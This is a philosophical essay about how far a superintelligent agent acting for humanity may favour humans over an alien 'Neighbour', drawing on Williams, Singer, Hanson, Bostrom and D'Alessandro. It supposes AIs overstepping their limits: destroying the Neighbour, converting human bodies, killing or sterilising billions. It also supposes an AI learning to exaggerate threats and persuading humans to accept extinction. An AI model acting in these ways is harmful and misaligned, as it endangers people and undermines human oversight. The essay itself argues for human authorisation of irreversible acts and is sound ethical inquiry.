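The philosopher Bernard Williams defended a stronger loyalty to humanity. In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), he argues that humans are more important to humans, and he sees nothing irrational in that. When we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we try to rescue them without first asking how intelligent or self-aware each one is. Williams denies that humans are important from the point of view of the universe, because he thinks there is no such point of view.

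Williams imagines aliens who are benevolent, reasonable and better than humans at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much loyalty to one's own species or culture causes conflict, so they plan to painlessly remove humans' prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities. Some humans would collaborate, but those who resisted could appeal to loyalty to their species, much as an ethnic group resisting assimilation might appeal to loyalty to the group.

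Williams then supposes that the aliens decide things will never improve in this part of the universe until humans are gone. People who accepted only universal moral principles might have to agree. He thinks the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

According to Grau's *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016), Peter Singer answers that he is on the side that does what is right. Singer finds it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge would decide to remove humanity. But if removing humanity really were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he thinks humans should set aside their tribal instincts and accept it.

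Julian Savulescu argues that what matters morally is being a person, not belonging to a species. He points out that we would probably not mind discovering that half of humanity was made of silicon rather than carbon. Grau replies that we would still think of the silicon half as human, because the everyday idea of a human being does not depend on chemistry or genes. Savulescu allows that humans might resist the aliens out of self-interest even if morality told them to submit. I think Grau is right to object that this changes the subject, since Williams was asking whether resistance could be morally justified. Patrone (2013), in *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’*, also defends Williams against Savulescu.

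Williams also objects to guiding our actions by imagining an impartial observer who takes on all the world's suffering. He thinks that anyone who really took on that suffering would find it unbearable and want to destroy the planet. Singer and Savulescu answer that he has left out happiness. Grau doubts that any amount of happiness would console a sane person who felt so much pain. An AI might be able to weigh suffering against happiness without being overwhelmed, so Williams's argument applies less well to it than to humans.

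Even if Williams is right about the aliens, his argument gives the agent little support for attacking the Neighbour. His resisters are defending themselves against aliens who have come to interfere with them, whereas humanity's agent would be the one interfering with the Neighbour. If it imposed a technological ceiling for everyone's good, it would be acting much like the aliens, and the Neighbour's people could resist out of loyalty to their own kind. Williams suggests that species too different to live together might agree to keep their distance and not attack each other. He also warns that appeals to group loyalty often come with lies and violence. Neither he nor Grau says how much weight loyalty to one's species should have.

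Singer's view protects the Neighbour better because it gives human lives no extra weight. But it could be dangerous for humans if the rivals were superbeneficiaries, the subject of Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. An agent that accepted Singer's view might have to give such rivals most of what humans own.

### Rivals as descendants

Robin Hanson, an economist and former AI researcher, argues in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) that AIs will be humanity's descendants and that it is a mistake to treat them as an alien species. He says that for at least ten thousand years people have passed on more of what shapes their behaviour through culture than through DNA, and that AIs will inherit human culture, including laughter, friendship, law and democracy.

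Hanson objects to preventing rivals from coming into existence. He compares stopping AI to forbidding anyone to leave Earth, for fear that people in space will one day outnumber those on Earth and kill them. Each group might reasonably take its own side once both exist, but he sees no general reason to be hostile to one kind of descendant before anyone has left.

He adds in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* that humanity's biological descendants will also have unfamiliar values, grow richer than their ancestors and push them out of power, perhaps violently. He suspects that people fear AIs more than they fear these descendants mainly because AIs seem foreign. He thinks law and competition do more than goodwill to keep the peace among humans, and so might also keep it between humans and AIs.

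Hanson is right that unfamiliarity alone is a poor reason to suppress anyone. If an agent serves humanity for centuries, the people it serves will change a great deal. If a settlement of altered humans develops strange tastes, its members may still be part of the humanity the agent serves, so the agent can't treat them as rivals merely because they differ from people today.

But the argument does not settle how dangerous AIs would be. Joe Carlsmith reconstructs it in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* and notes that it depends crucially on a factual premise, that AIs are no more likely than future humans to kill everyone or make the future worthless. If AIs are more likely to do so, fear of them is not just prejudice. Parents may lock the door against a violent son even though he is their descendant. Hanson also appeals to natural selection, which favors instincts for protecting one's descendants,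 but what evolution favors is not always right. None of this applies to the original Neighbour, which is not descended from humans.

### Three instructions for a superintelligence

The agent's designers could give it a more general instruction instead of deciding in advance how far it may favor humans. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses several such instructions.

The designers could tell the AI to do whatever is morally right and rely on its intelligence to work out what that is. Such an AI would not side with humanity in particular. It would almost certainly leave the Neighbour alive, because few moral theories would permit destroying it, but it might not spare humans. If the right thing were to create as much pleasure as possible, the AI might turn all available matter, including human bodies, into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently. It would then do the same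 to the Neighbour. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith compares utilitarianism in this respect to an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips. Bostrom would rather reserve one galaxy for humans and their descendants, even if that were not quite the morally best outcome.

They could instead tell it to follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", an idea from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Roughly, the AI would do what humans would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, as far as those wishes agreed. The Neighbour's wishes would count only if these idealized humans cared about them, which they might well do, but the instruction doesn't guarantee it. Yudkowsky wants the AI to require less agreement to rule out an action than to take it, so a large minority might be able to block an attack.

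Bostrom also considers combining the two, so that the AI would choose, from the morally permissible actions, the one that idealized humans would prefer. This fits Locke's point about delegation, because humans could direct their agent, but not to do wrong. If destroying the Neighbour is impermissible, the AI would not do it even if every idealized human wanted it to.

| Instruction | Destroying the Neighbour | Refusing it a useful but risky technology |
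|---|---|---|
| Do what is right | Almost certainly ruled out | Only if refusing is right, whatever humans want |
| Follow humanity's idealized wishes | Depends on those wishes | Depends on those wishes |
| Follow those wishes within what is permissible | Ruled out if it is impermissible | If refusing is permissible and idealized humans prefer it |

The combined instruction seems best for an agent that acts on humanity's behalf. But if only the best available action is ever permissible, as strict utilitarians believe, the instruction leaves no room for human wishes and could be as dangerous to humans as telling the AI to do what is right. It also requires the AI to judge correctly what is permissible. Bostrom therefore adds that the AI should shut itself down in a controlled way if the instruction turns out to have no clear meaning.

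### Why rules against harm may not protect humans

D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that an AI governed by standard deontological rules could still threaten humanity. Designers might hope to avoid such dangers with these rules, which forbid acts such as killing the innocent even when those acts would do some good. But many deontologists also think the reasons against harming people are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them, and having a child brings about the child's pains as well as its pleasures. If a harmful act is permissible only when it does ten times as much good as harm, then creating a life with three times as much good as bad would be wrong.

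Most people would take this as a reason to reject the rule, but an AI might take it as a reason to stop humans from having children. If the AI expected humans to use it to settle the galaxy, it might conclude that it would soon help create an enormous number of people, and that creating each one would be a serious wrong. Some deontologists hold that a person may violate a few rights now to avoid violating many more later. An AI that accepted this view might painlessly kill ten billion people to avoid helping to create 10²³. If it thought killing was always forbidden, it might instead sterilize people or persuade them to stop having children.

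Such an AI would also be dangerous to the Neighbour. It might sterilize the Neighbour's people to spare their future children from suffering, even if they posed no threat to anyone. An absolute rule against risking serious harm would not help, because nearly every action carries some tiny risk of it, so the rule would leave the AI unable to act.

D'Alessandro concludes that designers should put safety before morality when the two conflict and the risk of catastrophe is great enough. One of his reasons is that people can usually reverse a safety measure but not extinction. He defines a safe AI as one that does not unduly harm or endanger humans "(and other sentient beings, perhaps)". Without the words in brackets, an AI that exterminated the Neighbour could count as safe. The Neighbour's extinction would be as irreversible as humanity's, so a definition of safety should cover both.

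### Who checks the agent's judgement

Even an agent with good values would be judging a dispute while representing one side. The people it serves may die if it underestimates the danger, whereas an attack based on an overestimate would harm strangers who can't complain to anyone on Earth. Humans who correct the agent's mistakes will mostly notice the ones that hurt humans, so it may learn to exaggerate threats.

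Independent forecasts would help, though they might differ widely. Hanson's article on AI risk quotes a report of a study by Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock on the chance that AI would leave fewer than 5,000 humans alive by 2100. The median AI expert put it at 3.9%, while the median "superforecaster", someone with a strong record of predictions, put it at 0.38%. If a second forecaster put the danger from the Neighbour at 0.5% rather than 5%, the weight needed to justify destroying it would rise from 20 to 200. Even a restraint that harmed each member only 2% as much as death would need a weight above 4.

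The agent's moral judgement could also be wrong. D'Alessandro points out that humans can trust it only if they chose the right principles, the training instilled them, and the AI applies them correctly or, where it can't apply them directly, approximates them well. If we count these as four independent conditions, each 97% likely to hold, there is an 11% chance that at least one fails, which is more than twice the risk the agent wants to remove.

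These doubts are a good reason to require explicit human authorization for irreversible acts. Nuclear policy offers a precedent. In November 2024 the presidents of the United States and China agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Waiting for approval could be disastrous if missiles were already on their way, but the agent estimates a 5% danger from the Neighbour over 200 years. If that danger is spread evenly, a year's delay exposes humanity to a risk of only about 0.025%.

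Authorization by itself would not justify an attack, since humans can't authorize what they may not do themselves. Voters would also depend on the agent for most of their evidence, and D'Alessandro warns that a superhumanly persuasive AI might talk humans into accepting their own extinction. The agent should therefore give its evidence to people who can check it without its help, and should not campaign for an attack. If humans can't agree, it should leave the Neighbour alone.

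The same rule would apply to some friendly acts. Once the agent has revealed that humanity exists or given the Neighbour a technology, it can't take the knowledge back. Contact may be the best way to prevent a war, but it also exposes every human to a new risk, so humans should make that decision too.

Sometimes waiting has irreversible effects. If an asteroid were going to hit the Neighbour before humans could decide what to do, the agent should deflect the asteroid and leave humans to decide later how to deal with the danger the Neighbour poses.
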